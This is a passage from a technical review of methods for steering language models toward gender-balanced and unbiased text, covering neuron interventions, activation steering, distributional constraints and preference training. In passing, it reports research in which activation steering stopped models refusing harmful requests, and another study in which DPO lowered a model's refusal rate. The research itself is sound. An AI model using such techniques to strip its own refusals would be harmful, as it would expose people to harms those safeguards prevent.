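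Suau and colleagues found that setting such neurons to zero did not remove a concept. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) nevertheless uses deactivation to steer between feminine, masculine and neutral wording. The researchers ran sentences of each kind through Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two open models with seven to eight billion parameters. They scored each neuron by how much stronger and more frequent its activity was for one kind than for the other two, and kept those with a clear difference. On the larger of their datasets, which has 8,600 sentences of each kind, most of these neurons were in the first one to three layers of each model.

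They then switched off the neurons for two of the forms and asked the models to rewrite sentences in the third. The table shows the percentage-point change in the shares of gendered and neutral terms, compared with the same request with no neurons switched off.

| Model and requested form | Feminine terms | Masculine terms | Neutral terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, feminine | +0.17 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
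| Qwen 2.5, neutral | −0.01 | −0.03 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.1, feminine | +0.89 | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1, neutral | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.31 |

These changes are small. In 20-word sentences, 0.17 points is one extra feminine term in about 30 sentences. Most of the effect comes from the prompt, and for neutral wording in Llama 3.1 the intervention made the result worse. Two older ways of choosing neurons had much larger side effects. One lowered the share of neutral terms by more than ten points when Llama 3.1 had to write neutrally.

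Human ratings look better. Two annotators checked 200 outputs and found the requested gender in 99% and 94% of them, compared with 85% and 87% without the intervention. They disagreed about whether the intervention preserved meaning. One annotator's ratings rose slightly, from 98% to 100%, while the other's fell from 93% to 86%.

You et al. concede that their word counts may miss subtler bias. For example, changing "he" to "they" makes a sentence's wording gender-neutral without changing who gets credit for the work.

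### Steering compared with prompting

In some steering experiments, the model avoids a stereotype only by producing nonsense. In one example that *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) counts as successful mitigation, the steered model continued "Women are not suitable for" with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998".

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that every steering vector it tested had a positive effect on average, though steering can have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Vectors worked better when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions.

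Steering can also change behaviour unintentionally. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small models to reduce bias, reduce false statements, or stop them refusing harmful requests, then measured their other behaviour. Steering against false statements moved the models' political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Two methods that remove a direction reduced bias most consistently, but bias was much harder to change than refusal. The bias tests used multiple-choice and agree-or-disagree questions, so they are weak evidence of how a steered model would portray people in a letter.

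An instruction in the prompt also changes the internal states. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured these changes by running the same text through a model with and without the instruction. The changes were large at some tokens and tiny at others, whereas standard steering adds the same vector at every token. They therefore trained a small function that computes from each state how far to shift it, using the changes caused by successful prompts as the target. The last column below shows the version that does this in every layer.

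| Test | Model | Prompt | Same vector at every token | Strength set per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 concepts, scored 0 to 2 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 500 concepts, scored 0 to 2 | Gemma-2-9B | 1.08 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Personality traits, scored 0 to 100 | Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 92.5 |
| Personality traits, scored 0 to 100 | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |

The personality comparison uses texts of equal coherence. The simple vector, a difference between two averages applied in one layer, scores far worse than a prompt. The trained version scores slightly or clearly better than a prompt, but on the smaller Gemma model its answers were less relevant to the question.

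Neither prompting nor steering was consistently better at getting models to follow instructions about format. Gemma-2-9B followed 86% of them when they were in the prompt and 72% with the best steering method alone, while Mistral-7B followed 62% and 69%. With the best combination of prompt and steering, Gemma-2-9B followed 93% and Mistral-7B 86%. For a stated principle, steering looks more useful as an addition to the prompt than as a replacement, especially since Heyman and Vandeputte need a prompt that works before they can train their method. None of these tests involved a norm about how to portray people.

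### Errors in the score

A method that steers text by a score also reproduces the score's errors. In 2021, Xu and colleagues reported in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that methods for reducing toxicity, including PPLM and GeDi, made models worse at handling African American English and texts that mention minority groups. The methods had relied on misleading correlations in the toxicity datasets.

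*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews where such correlations come from. In a 2019 study, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect, so part of the error came from the people who labelled the data. Another study that year found the same bias in classifiers trained on five datasets. A 2022 study found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *How AI Fails* (2025) presents a teaching tool built around this problem, with 10,000 tweets in each of two dialects for comparison.

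Score-guided decoding magnifies these errors. Suppose two continuations are equally harmless, but the classifier gives the one in standard English a 0.9 chance of being non-toxic and the one in African American English 0.8. The second loses about a ninth of its probability relative to the first at ω = 1, and more than two thirds at ω = 10.

A classifier can learn to treat words for groups of people as signs of toxicity if those words occur often in its abusive training examples. A sexism classifier with this flaw could wrongly mark a woman's account of harassment as sexist, and a model guided by it would tend to avoid the subject. The usual evaluations would not reveal this. Weng and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both measure toxicity mainly with Perspective, a Google classifier, so a text that Perspective wrongly marks as toxic counts as a failure of control.

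Activation steering can work without a classifier, but it still depends on labelled examples. If the texts chosen to represent "unbiased" writing are also more formal, the steering vector will also make the output more formal.

### Whether equality is a direction

Good evidence supports a gender direction, at least as an approximation. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) built one from nine word pairs and found that a single direction captured most of the difference in recent models, though Mistral-7B seemed to need two. The neutral neurons in You and colleagues' study suggest that neutral wording is more than a midpoint between masculine and feminine. *MAxBench* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly think concepts can span several dimensions.

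Gendered style may have its own direction in a model's internal states. Van Koevering and Field extracted one from Llama-3.2-3B to steer the model's writing towards the hedged or direct style of their rewritten requests. Because this direction concerns how a text sounds rather than whom it describes, removing a direction built from "he" and "she" may not remove the style direction.

Finding a direction also does not prove that the model uses it. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that a classifier that can predict gender from the model's internal states shows only that the information is there. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the states and observe the output, as Suau and colleagues did.

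Equality is harder to represent in this way because it depends on how descriptions of different people compare. Whether "She leads the project" is equal treatment depends on what the text says about him. Equality also has no obvious word pairs, and examples of unequal treatment range from missing credit to remarks about looks. The differences between equal and unequal examples may therefore point in many directions, and steering vectors work badly when they do. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) treats fairness as one of several moral concerns, each with its own direction. But steering along a direction that distinguishes texts about fairness from texts about loyalty would not necessarily make a reference letter fair. When researchers strengthened the "gender bias awareness" component in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model started commenting on stereotypes.

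In their study of difference awareness, Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons linked to two ideas of fairness. They gave open models the same question with a label saying either that the groups should be treated equally or that a difference between them mattered, and selected the 100 neurons per layer whose activity changed most in each direction. Switching off the equal-treatment neurons lowered accuracy by 35% on average on questions where equal treatment was correct, while switching off the difference neurons lowered it by 17% where a distinction was correct. Switching off random sets of the same size had much less effect.

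This suggests that models process the two ideas at least partly separately. The evidence is limited because the researchers selected new neurons for every question, the questions in this experiment concerned race, and some of the neurons may only respond to the label. But if the result holds for gender, strengthening "equality" could strengthen equal treatment even where a difference matters. A model steered that way might recommend the same starting dose of zolpidem to women and men.

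## Balance across many texts

Scores and steering vectors act on one text at a time, but equal representation is a property of many texts. A biography of a male engineer could come from a model that writes about women half the time or from one that never does. A few texts can reveal a large skew. If a model writes about women 7.4% of the time, ten biographies in a row will all be about men in 46% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for a balanced model. Detecting a small skew requires many more texts, because a sample of 400 biographies still has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

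Filtering does not produce balance either. A test based only on the subject's gender can pass every biography, which leaves the share of women at 7.4%, or pass only those of women, which raises it to 100%. To reach half, a program would have to pass every biography of a woman and a random 8% of those of men. Two identical texts could then get different results, so the result would no longer depend only on the text.

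### A required average

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, describe each text x by a feature φ(x), which might be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 if it is not. A distributional constraint fixes the average of this feature over everything the model writes:

Σ p(x) × φ(x) = μ

Here p is the distribution of the controlled model and μ is the target average, which is 0.5 for an even split. A pointwise constraint is the special case in which μ is 1, because the average can reach 1 only if every text has the feature. The two kinds of constraint can apply together, for example if every text must be about sport and half must mention a female character.

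Many distributions have the right average. A model that wrote one fixed biography of Marie Curie half the time and one of Albert Einstein the other half would satisfy the constraint and be useless. Khalifa and colleagues' method, Generation with Distributional Control, therefore chooses the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model a. It has the form

p(x) = a(x) × exp(λ·φ(x)) / Z

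Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With several features, λ·φ(x) is the sum of each feature multiplied by its own λ.

The proof compares p with any other distribution c that has the required averages:

KL(c ‖ a) = KL(c ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ a)

This holds because log(c/a) is the sum of log(c/p) and log(p/a). Since log(p/a) equals λ·φ(x) − log Z, its average depends only on the average of φ, which is the same for c and p. KL(c ‖ p) is positive unless c equals p, so every alternative c is further from the base model than p is. As λ grows without limit, the probability of texts that lack the feature falls to zero, and p becomes the ideal constrained distribution for a pointwise constraint.

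Reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the base model leads to the same form, with 1/β in place of λ. With that method, the developer chooses β, which determines the share of women, whereas Khalifa and colleagues choose the share first and compute λ from it.

### From 7.4% to half

Their base model was a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, and 7.4% of its biographies were about women. The odds of a woman were therefore 0.074/0.926, or about 0.08. An even split means odds of 1, so the odds must rise by a factor of about 12.5. Since exp(λ) multiplies the odds, λ is ln 12.5, or about 2.53. The least possible cost is

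0.5 × ln(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.926) ≈ 0.65 nats

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.

This shortcut fails when several features overlap, so a program finds λ by weighted sampling. It draws many texts from the base model, gives each a weight of exp(λ·φ(x)), and computes the weighted averages of the features. It then adjusts λ until these averages are close to the targets. If 74 of 1,000 sampled biographies are about women, their weighted share is 18% with λ at 1, 37% with λ at 2 and 50% with λ at 2.53. The program can reuse the same sample to test every value of λ.

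The formula scores finished texts, but a model needs probabilities for the next token. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a second model to approximate p using distributional policy gradient, the kind of training that GUARD later used. This training gives more weight to texts that the model writes too rarely. At the start, a biography of a woman gets 12.5 times as much weight as one of a man.

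The trained model wrote about women in 36.7% of biographies, according to the paper's table (the text gives 35.6%). The odds of a biography being about a woman had risen by a factor of about 7, not 12.5. Four further experiments also required every biography to be about a given field.

| Required field | Women (target 50%) | Texts in the field (target 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | – |
| Sports | 31.9% | 92.9% |
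| Art | 36.6% | 88.6% |
| Business | 37.7% | 82.4% |
| Science | 28.8% | 74.7% |

Science was the hardest because the base model hardly ever wrote about female scientists. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, found that 1.8% of the base model's biographies were about scientists and only 0.14% were about female scientists. Given these figures, writing only about scientists, half of them women, requires a KL divergence from the base model of at least 4.6 nats, about seven times as much as gender balance alone.

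Eikema and colleagues closed most of the gap by rejecting some of the trained model's texts. They accept a text with probability

min( 1, a(x) × exp(λ·φ(x)) / (k × q(x)) )

where q(x) is its probability under the trained model and k is a constant. A larger k rejects more texts and brings the accepted ones closer to p. When they kept one text in ten, 44.8% were about women and 99.7% about scientists. When they kept one in a thousand, the figures were 49.5% and 99.8%. The target distribution was therefore sound, and the training had failed to reach it. Both studies belong to the history of the field, since GPT-2 dates from 2019, but the mathematics applies to any language model.

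### What an equal average leaves in place

The distribution with the least KL divergence from the base model keeps as much of that model as possible, including its stereotypes. Suppose a model writes only about actors and footballers, and a developer applies the formula with a single target of 50% women. The starting numbers are invented.

| | Share of biographies before | Share after | Women before | Women after |
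|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 22% | 53% | 30% | 84% |
| Footballers | 78% | 47% | 1% | 11% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 7% | 50% |

The texts are balanced between women and men overall, but most of the actors are now women and nearly all the footballers are still men. The model also writes about actors more than twice as often as before, because that is an easy way to include more women. A developer who wants balance within each profession has to set a target for each one.

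Newer models have a similar pattern, although their developers may never have set a target. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. GPT2-XL, an older model included for comparison, had male protagonists in 82% of its stories. The newer models mostly wrote about women, typically in 65% to just over 80% of stories. Yet for all ten models, the ranking of occupations from most female to most male matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched US labour statistics.

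Chen and colleagues suspect that training after the initial stage caused the shift towards women, but GPT-2 differs from newer models in many other ways. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, provide better evidence because they compared successive versions of a single model, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, across 15 occupations. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Carpenters were still almost always male. The fine-tuning data does not explain the shift, because it contains only 7.7% more words for women than for men and its mentions of these occupations are mostly about men.

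The shift does not extend to every kind of story. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a story about a talking animal of unstated gender. Across 23,800 stories, 40.6% used masculine pronouns for the animal and 2.2% used feminine ones, while the rest used neutral pronouns or none. The highest feminine share for any model was 3.8%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which favours women in stories about workers, was among the six and rarely made the animal female. Finkley and colleagues had expected that developers would have corrected stories about human occupations but not stories about animals. If they are right, a developer has to measure the gender balance separately for each kind of request.

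### Asking for a proportion

Stating a proportion in the prompt works badly when each text comes from a separate request. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked six models for 1,000 descriptions each of a person in a coat, one per request, and told them that 50.5% of the people should be women. GPT-4o made 25.0% of them women and Llama-4 made 97.2%. The closest was DeepSeek-V3.2, with 39.6%. A model answering one request has no access to its other 999 answers, so it can't keep count. The proportion comes out right only if the model's own probabilities for the two genders happen to be about equal.

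A model can keep count if it writes many texts in one response. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) describes a method that puts a model's own explanations of its bias into the prompt. With this method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of 25 occupations. GPT-4 Turbo did so for only 8 and wrote more about women for the rest. Twenty-four tosses of a fair coin give exactly 12 heads only 16% of the time, so Claude was probably balancing each batch rather than choosing at random.

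Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, found a way to make a model's choices more random across separate requests. They tell the model to write a random string first and derive its choice from that. For example, the model might add up the characters' numerical codes and choose one option if the total is even and the other if it is odd. For a coin that should land on heads 30% of the time, the method reduced DeepSeek-R1's divergence from the target from 0.070 to 0.0015, where zero is a perfect match. An ordinary random number generator scored 0.0019. The model must be able to do the arithmetic reliably, and models with fewer than about eight billion parameters may fail. Misaki and Akiba did not test the method on gender.

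An operator can also have a program add "write about a woman" or "write about a man" to each prompt at random, with equal odds. This turns a distributional constraint into a pointwise one for each request, which models handle much better. When Gadhia and colleagues stated a character's gender, a classifier found that gender in 90.5% of the stories, even though a quarter of them came from a base model not trained to follow instructions.

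However, stating the gender also affects how varied the stories are. In the same experiments, later training made stories about men more varied by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the gain was 0.27 after fine-tuning and not statistically significant after the later stages. This difference largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself. A coin toss could therefore produce equal numbers of women and men while making the stories about women more alike. The program also has to recognise which requests leave gender open. This is easy in a tool that only writes biographies and much harder in a general chatbot.

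### Training for a proportion

Developers can instead train the model to produce the proportion they want. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 on 210 sets of personal details with roughly balanced genders, birth years and birthplaces. Before fine-tuning, 966 of 1,000 fictional biographies were about women. Afterwards, 487 were about women, 478 about men and 34 about non-binary people. Each biography was a form with a separate field for gender, so the model chose the gender in a single word near the beginning.

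Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tested both short answers and stories in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*. Their own method makes the model begin each answer with a special token for "man" or "woman". One part of the training brings the probabilities of these tokens close to the target, and another teaches the model to write text that fits the token. The table shows the average distance from the target in percentage points, calculated from their results for four small open models and occupations in the UK and the US.

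| Method | Short answers, target half | Short answers, target labour statistics | Stories, target half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 31 | 19 | 34 |
| Proportion stated in the prompt | 30 | 23 | 32 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7 | 16 | 34 |
| DPO | 50 | 18 | 33 |
| Special tokens | 7 | 10 | 34 |

An error of 7 points is small, because each figure is based on 100 answers per occupation, and 100 tosses of a fair coin miss an even split by 4 points on average. For an even split, ordinary fine-tuning on balanced examples did as well as the new method. The special tokens helped mainly when the target differed between occupations.

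DPO's error of 50 points means that the model always chose the same gender. Even in theory, DPO is unsuited to this task. If half the training pairs prefer a woman and half prefer a man, the loss is lowest when the model keeps the base model's ratio between the two, so the original skew should remain. In practice, the training was unstable and made the skew complete.

No method had much effect on stories. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer. As of 2026, training can bring a small model close to a target proportion when gender is a short, explicit answer, but these results don't support using it to balance fiction.

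### Which proportion to aim for

A publisher who wants 50 stories about American construction workers could ask for 25 to be about women. It could instead match the labour statistics and ask for two, since Jiang and colleagues put women's share of construction and extraction jobs at about 4% in 2024. The argument for matching the statistics is accuracy. Readers may form their idea of a workforce from such stories, and Chen and colleagues warn that too many women could create new stereotypes or misrepresent who does the work. The argument for an equal split is that the characters are invented, so no fact requires them to be men, and that copying the present workforce helps to keep it as it is. For Jiang and colleagues, the choice depends on the application. They consider real proportions essential in areas such as medical diagnosis, but note that a user may want equal proportions in educational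 texts.

Labour statistics are also an inexact target, because they vary by country and year and their categories are broad. For example, Gadhia and colleagues had to compare "scientist" with a category that covers all life, physical and social science occupations. They treat the statistics as a point of reference, not as a goal. Still, some results miss any plausible target. *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) found that 1% of the software engineers in stories by Gemini 1.5 Pro were men, compared with 80% in US statistics.

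With real people, the historical record limits the choice but does not determine it. By 2023, five of the more than 200 laureates of the Nobel Prize in Physics were women, and a complete list must show that proportion. A schoolbook with ten biographies of laureates could include all five women and still be accurate. Its author must decide whether the book is meant to show who won the prize or who can do physics.

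An even split between women and men is the easiest target to defend for invented characters whose gender the prompt leaves open. Labour statistics suit texts meant to describe a workforce, such as a simulated survey. An even split leaves out non-binary characters, so a developer who wants them has to include them in the target, as the data for the Llama-2 biographies did.

### One user sees one text

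One objection to distributional constraints is that they improve the developer's statistics without helping the people who read the texts. Someone who asks once for a story about a surgeon gets a story about either a man or a woman, and can't see whether the other million stories are balanced. A user who gets a stereotyped story gains nothing from a stranger's better one.

The objection is strong when the user has already specified the person. A reference letter for a named woman has no gender left to balance, and its fairness depends on how it describes her. But when a prompt leaves gender open, the model has to choose, and the probability of each choice applies to that single request. If each gender has a probability of one half, a user is as likely to read about a female surgeon as a male one, whatever other users get. Balance in this sense must hold for each prompt and not just in total,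 which rules out a model that makes every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man. A teacher who asks for thirty stories would also notice directly whether the genders were balanced.

A model could avoid the choice by leaving out the character's gender. More than half of the models' animal stories did this, but when the models assigned a gender, it was masculine 95% of the time. People who completed nearly the same story wrote feminine characters in 13.4% of cases, about six times as often as the models. Finkley and colleagues therefore argue against making neutral wording the general solution and recommend spreading genders more equally across characters. Neutral wording can still be the better choice for a particular text, for instance when a teacher wants every child in the class to be able to identify with the bear.

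## Two requirements in the same text

A hundred reference letters can contain as many words for assertiveness as for kindness, and describe as many women as men, without a single letter that mentions both qualities. If every letter has to mention both, the condition is a conjunctive requirement, meaning one with two or more parts that must all hold in the same text. For two parts F and M,

P(F and M) = P(F) × P(M | F)

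Suppose 30% of a model's letters call the person assertive and 30% call the person kind. If the two descriptions occur independently, 9% of the letters include both, but if the model uses them as alternatives, there may be no letters that include both.

A balanced portrayal has to give women and men comparable attention, standing and credit in the same text. For descriptions of one person, researchers can use a narrower requirement that the text include at least one agentic word, which describes assertiveness or independence, and at least one communal word, which describes care or cooperation. Both are needed because stereotypes assign agentic words to men and communal words to women. If either kind were enough, a letter that described a female nurse only as caring would meet the requirement.

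### Six methods on one task

Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, tested six methods on this requirement with 72,561 short texts. The models had to complete "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words, or the same opening with one of 19 other occupations. A text passed if it contained at least one word from each of these lists:

- **Agentic:** ambitious, assertive, bold, confident, decisive, independent, self-reliant, competitive, adventurous, dominant
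- **Communal:** accommodating, caring, cooperative, empathetic, friendly, nurturing, supportive, compassionate, helpful, loyal

The prompt never mentioned the requirement, because Mahesh wanted to see whether a model could meet it without being told.

Two methods, prompting alone and a filter that kept texts with a word of either kind, used GPT-4o and two large Llama models without modifying them. Ctrl-G, which guarantees a rule during generation, ran on GPT-2 Large. The remaining three methods used Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. For supervised fine-tuning, a program filled 18 sentence templates with occupations and words from both lists to produce 750 examples, such as "Known for being bold yet caring, the nurse excelled." DPO used 750 pairs of preferred and rejected texts. In one pair, the preferred text had "ambitious and caring in their innovative designs" and the rejected one had "ambitious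 and driven to create bold structures". Nullspace projection edited the model's internal states to remove the directions that predict gender.

| Method | Texts with both kinds | Different word pairs | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone (GPT-4o) | 0% | 0 | about 65 |
| Ctrl-G, either kind required | 0% | 0 | 20.3 |
| Ctrl-G, both kinds required | 100% | 13 | 29.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.87% | 100 | 67.8 |
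| DPO | about 4.5% | 24 | 76.8 |
| Nullspace projection | 0.09% | 4 | 33.6 |

Filtering also produced no text with both an agentic and a communal word. When Ctrl-G had to include only one kind, 72% of its texts had just an agentic word and 28% just a communal one. Fine-tuning failed in only 20 of 15,000 texts, although five of the twenty occupations were not in its training examples.

The ten words of each kind allow 100 pairs, but Ctrl-G used only 13 of them and repeated phrases such as "confident and caring" across occupations. Its agentic words had an entropy of 0.48 bits, equivalent to about 1.4 equally common words. Mahesh traces this to beam search, a procedure that keeps extending the most probable drafts and therefore tends to produce clichés. Drawing tokens at random could give more variety under the same guarantee. The fine-tuned model used all twenty words almost equally often,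 probably because its training examples did, whereas writers would ordinarily call a plumber confident far more often than adventurous.

According to Mahesh's summary, Ctrl-G severely reduced fluency, but Ctrl-G's perplexity is less than half that of the fine-tuned model. The comparison is also unfair to the fine-tuned model, because GPT-2 Large both generated Ctrl-G's texts and computed the perplexities, and a model assigns low perplexity to the sentences it is most likely to generate.

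### The argument against preference learning

DPO's low score leads Mahesh to a claim about preference learning in general. The argument has five steps:

1. DPO learns from comparisons, such as "this balanced text is better than that unbalanced one".
2. Its loss falls whenever the balanced text gains on the unbalanced one, however rare both are.
3. A model can therefore lower the loss and still write mostly unbalanced texts.
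4. A conjunctive requirement is absolute, since every text must contain both parts.
5. Comparisons therefore cannot teach a conjunction, and a model needs positive examples.

Mahesh extends this conclusion to reinforcement learning from human feedback and other preference methods.

The first two steps are correct, since the loss depends only on how much one text's probability rises relative to the other's. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) translates such losses into logical formulas. The core of many of these formulas is the rule "if the model accepts the rejected text, it also accepts the preferred one". A model that accepts neither text satisfies this rule but violates the stronger rule "the model accepts the preferred text and does not accept the rejected one".

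However, the "and" in the stronger rule joins statements about two texts, whereas Mahesh's requirement joins two qualities of one text. Whoever chooses the preferred text applies Mahesh's requirement, so the loss does not need to express it. The loss in supervised fine-tuning contains no "and" either, since it only measures the probability the model assigns to each example. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, under mild assumptions, the method can represent every reward that fits its model of preferences, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. One such reward is 1 for texts with both kinds of words and 0 for all others.

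Step 3 describes what can happen during training, but the best solution for this reward is very different. That solution multiplies the odds of a balanced text by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. With a gap of 1 and β at 0.1, the value Mahesh used, the factor is about 22,000. If 0.1% of the base model's texts are balanced, the odds rise from 1 in 999 to about 22 to 1, so balanced texts make up 96% of the output.

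A gap of 1 is only a moderate preference, with the balanced text winning 73% of comparisons. In Mahesh's data the balanced text always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A rise from 0.1% to just 4.5% corresponds to a gap of 0.39, as if the balanced text had won only 60% of comparisons. The starting rate of 0.1% is assumed, because the study doesn't report one for Llama-3.1 8B before training.

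### Texts that the pairs leave out

The 96% is also based on the assumption that training determines the reward of every possible text. DPO only compares the texts in its pairs and, as *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) points out, ignores other plausible answers to the same prompt. Mahesh describes pairs of balanced and one-sided texts, but none with a neutral text such as "The nurse was standing by the window at the end of her shift", so the loss doesn't compare neutral texts with balanced ones.

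In the table below, balanced texts have a reward of 1 and one-sided texts have a reward of 0. Only the reward for neutral texts changes. The starting shares are invented.

| Words in the text | Base model | Neutral texts have reward 0 | Neutral texts have reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 0.1% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
| One kind | 15.0% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| Neither | 84.9% | 3.7% | 99.9% |

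Both trained models have exactly the same loss on the pairs, but one almost always meets the requirement and the other almost never does. Adding pairs in which the rejected text is neutral would give the two models different losses.

The real DPO model wrote neutral texts 66% of the time, which fits this explanation. But it also wrote one-sided texts 29% of the time, and it should have written almost none if it had learned the preferences in its training pairs. The missing comparisons can therefore be only part of the cause.

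The model combined agentic and communal words in the same text slightly more often than chance would predict, but it used each kind too rarely. About 22.9% of the texts had an agentic word and 15.4% had a communal one. If the two were unrelated, 3.5% of texts would have both, and 4.5% did. These results do not support Mahesh's suggestion that the model favored each kind of word but avoided combining them.

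### When the preferred text becomes less likely

Another possible cause is that DPO made the preferred texts less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers, so that neither long texts nor conflicting examples could explain the result. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

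The effect is strongest when the model represents the two texts in similar ways. Razin and colleagues measure this with the score

h⁺·h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of the model's internal states over the preferred and the rejected text. If h⁺ is (1, 0), a similar h⁻ of (0.9, 0.1) gives −0.1 and a very different one of (0, 1) gives −1. Pairs with high scores contributed most to the fall. Removing them prevented the loss of refusals, and did so better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred texts also lose probability on test data that the model has not trained on.

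Mahesh's example pair looks vulnerable to displacement because both texts begin with "ambitious and" and describe design work. The study does not report how the probabilities of the preferred texts changed, so we cannot tell how much displacement contributed.

The training settings may have mattered too. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was four times as high for fine-tuning as for DPO. With 750 examples, three passes and 16 examples per update, each method made only about 141 updates. *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends that developers without a suitable fine-tuned model first train one on the preferred texts. Mahesh describes no such step. This step would have made balanced texts common before DPO training began, whereas without it DPO had to raise the probability of texts the model hardly ever wrote.

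### Preference training that works on joint requirements

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) also used DPO to teach models to meet several requirements at once. They used the same Llama model and β as Mahesh, but a DPO learning rate ten times as high. Their test uses conversations in which the system prompt sets several conditions. The share of Llama's answers that met all of them rose from 55.9% to 60.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 66.7% with DPO. With Qwen-2.5 7B, fine-tuning lowered the share from 56.6% to 54.7%, while DPO raised it to 63.1%. DPO therefore did better than supervised fine-tuning, the reverse of Mahesh's result, although here the prompt stated the conditions and the models already met them more than half the time.

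Huang and colleagues also show that badly chosen pairs can mislead a model. Suppose one letter meets requirements A, B, C and D, while another meets D, E and F. If the letter that meets more requirements is preferred, the first one wins, and training also discourages E and F. They fix this by reversing the requirements that the preferred answer fails, such as changing "fewer than 200 words" to "at least 200 words" in the prompt, so that it meets every requirement. This raised the Llama model's share to 71.3%. Reversing requirements would be a poor choice for a gender-equality principle, because the reversed prompt would ask for an unequal portrayal and training would reward the model for providing one.

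Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, check each requirement with a small program that returns 1 or 0, then multiply the results, so the product is 1 only if every requirement is met. They also vary one requirement at a time and collect answers that satisfy the original instruction, the changed one or both. DPO on pairs of these answers raised the share of instructions that Llama-3.1 8B Instruct followed completely from 80.6% to 88.7% on a standard test of format and wording. On changed instructions, the share rose from 49.0% to 66.5%. The model also improved from 51.5% to 57.2% on a test that includes style and uses a judge model, though its training covered only requirements that code can check.

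Separate checks were also more accurate than one overall judgement. On 108 answers, the separate programs matched the official check 93 times and never passed a wrong answer. A language model that judged each answer as a whole matched it 75 times and passed four wrong answers.

In these experiments the models started with a fair success rate. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied a case closer to Mahesh's, an engineering task with two conditions. Only 2.6% of outputs met both before training, and DPO raised this to 9.5%. The share that met the first condition, with or without the second, rose from 26% to 87%, so after training most failures missed only the second.

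These results contradict the claim that training on preferences cannot teach a model to meet two requirements at once. Mahesh's experiment is still good evidence that 750 fixed pairs and a short training run may not be enough. The 9.5% on the engineering task is far below what fine-tuning achieved on Mahesh's simpler task. No form of DPO guarantees that every text will meet a given requirement.

### Rewards that a program can check

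Reinforcement learning can use the result of a program's check as the reward, without preference pairs. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) compared this approach with DPO on the same prompts, each with up to five requirements. DPO trained on pairs in which the preferred text met every requirement and the rejected text failed at least one. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The fine-tuned starting model scored 72.8% on a standard test. DPO raised the score to 76.9% and GRPO raised it to 85.8%.

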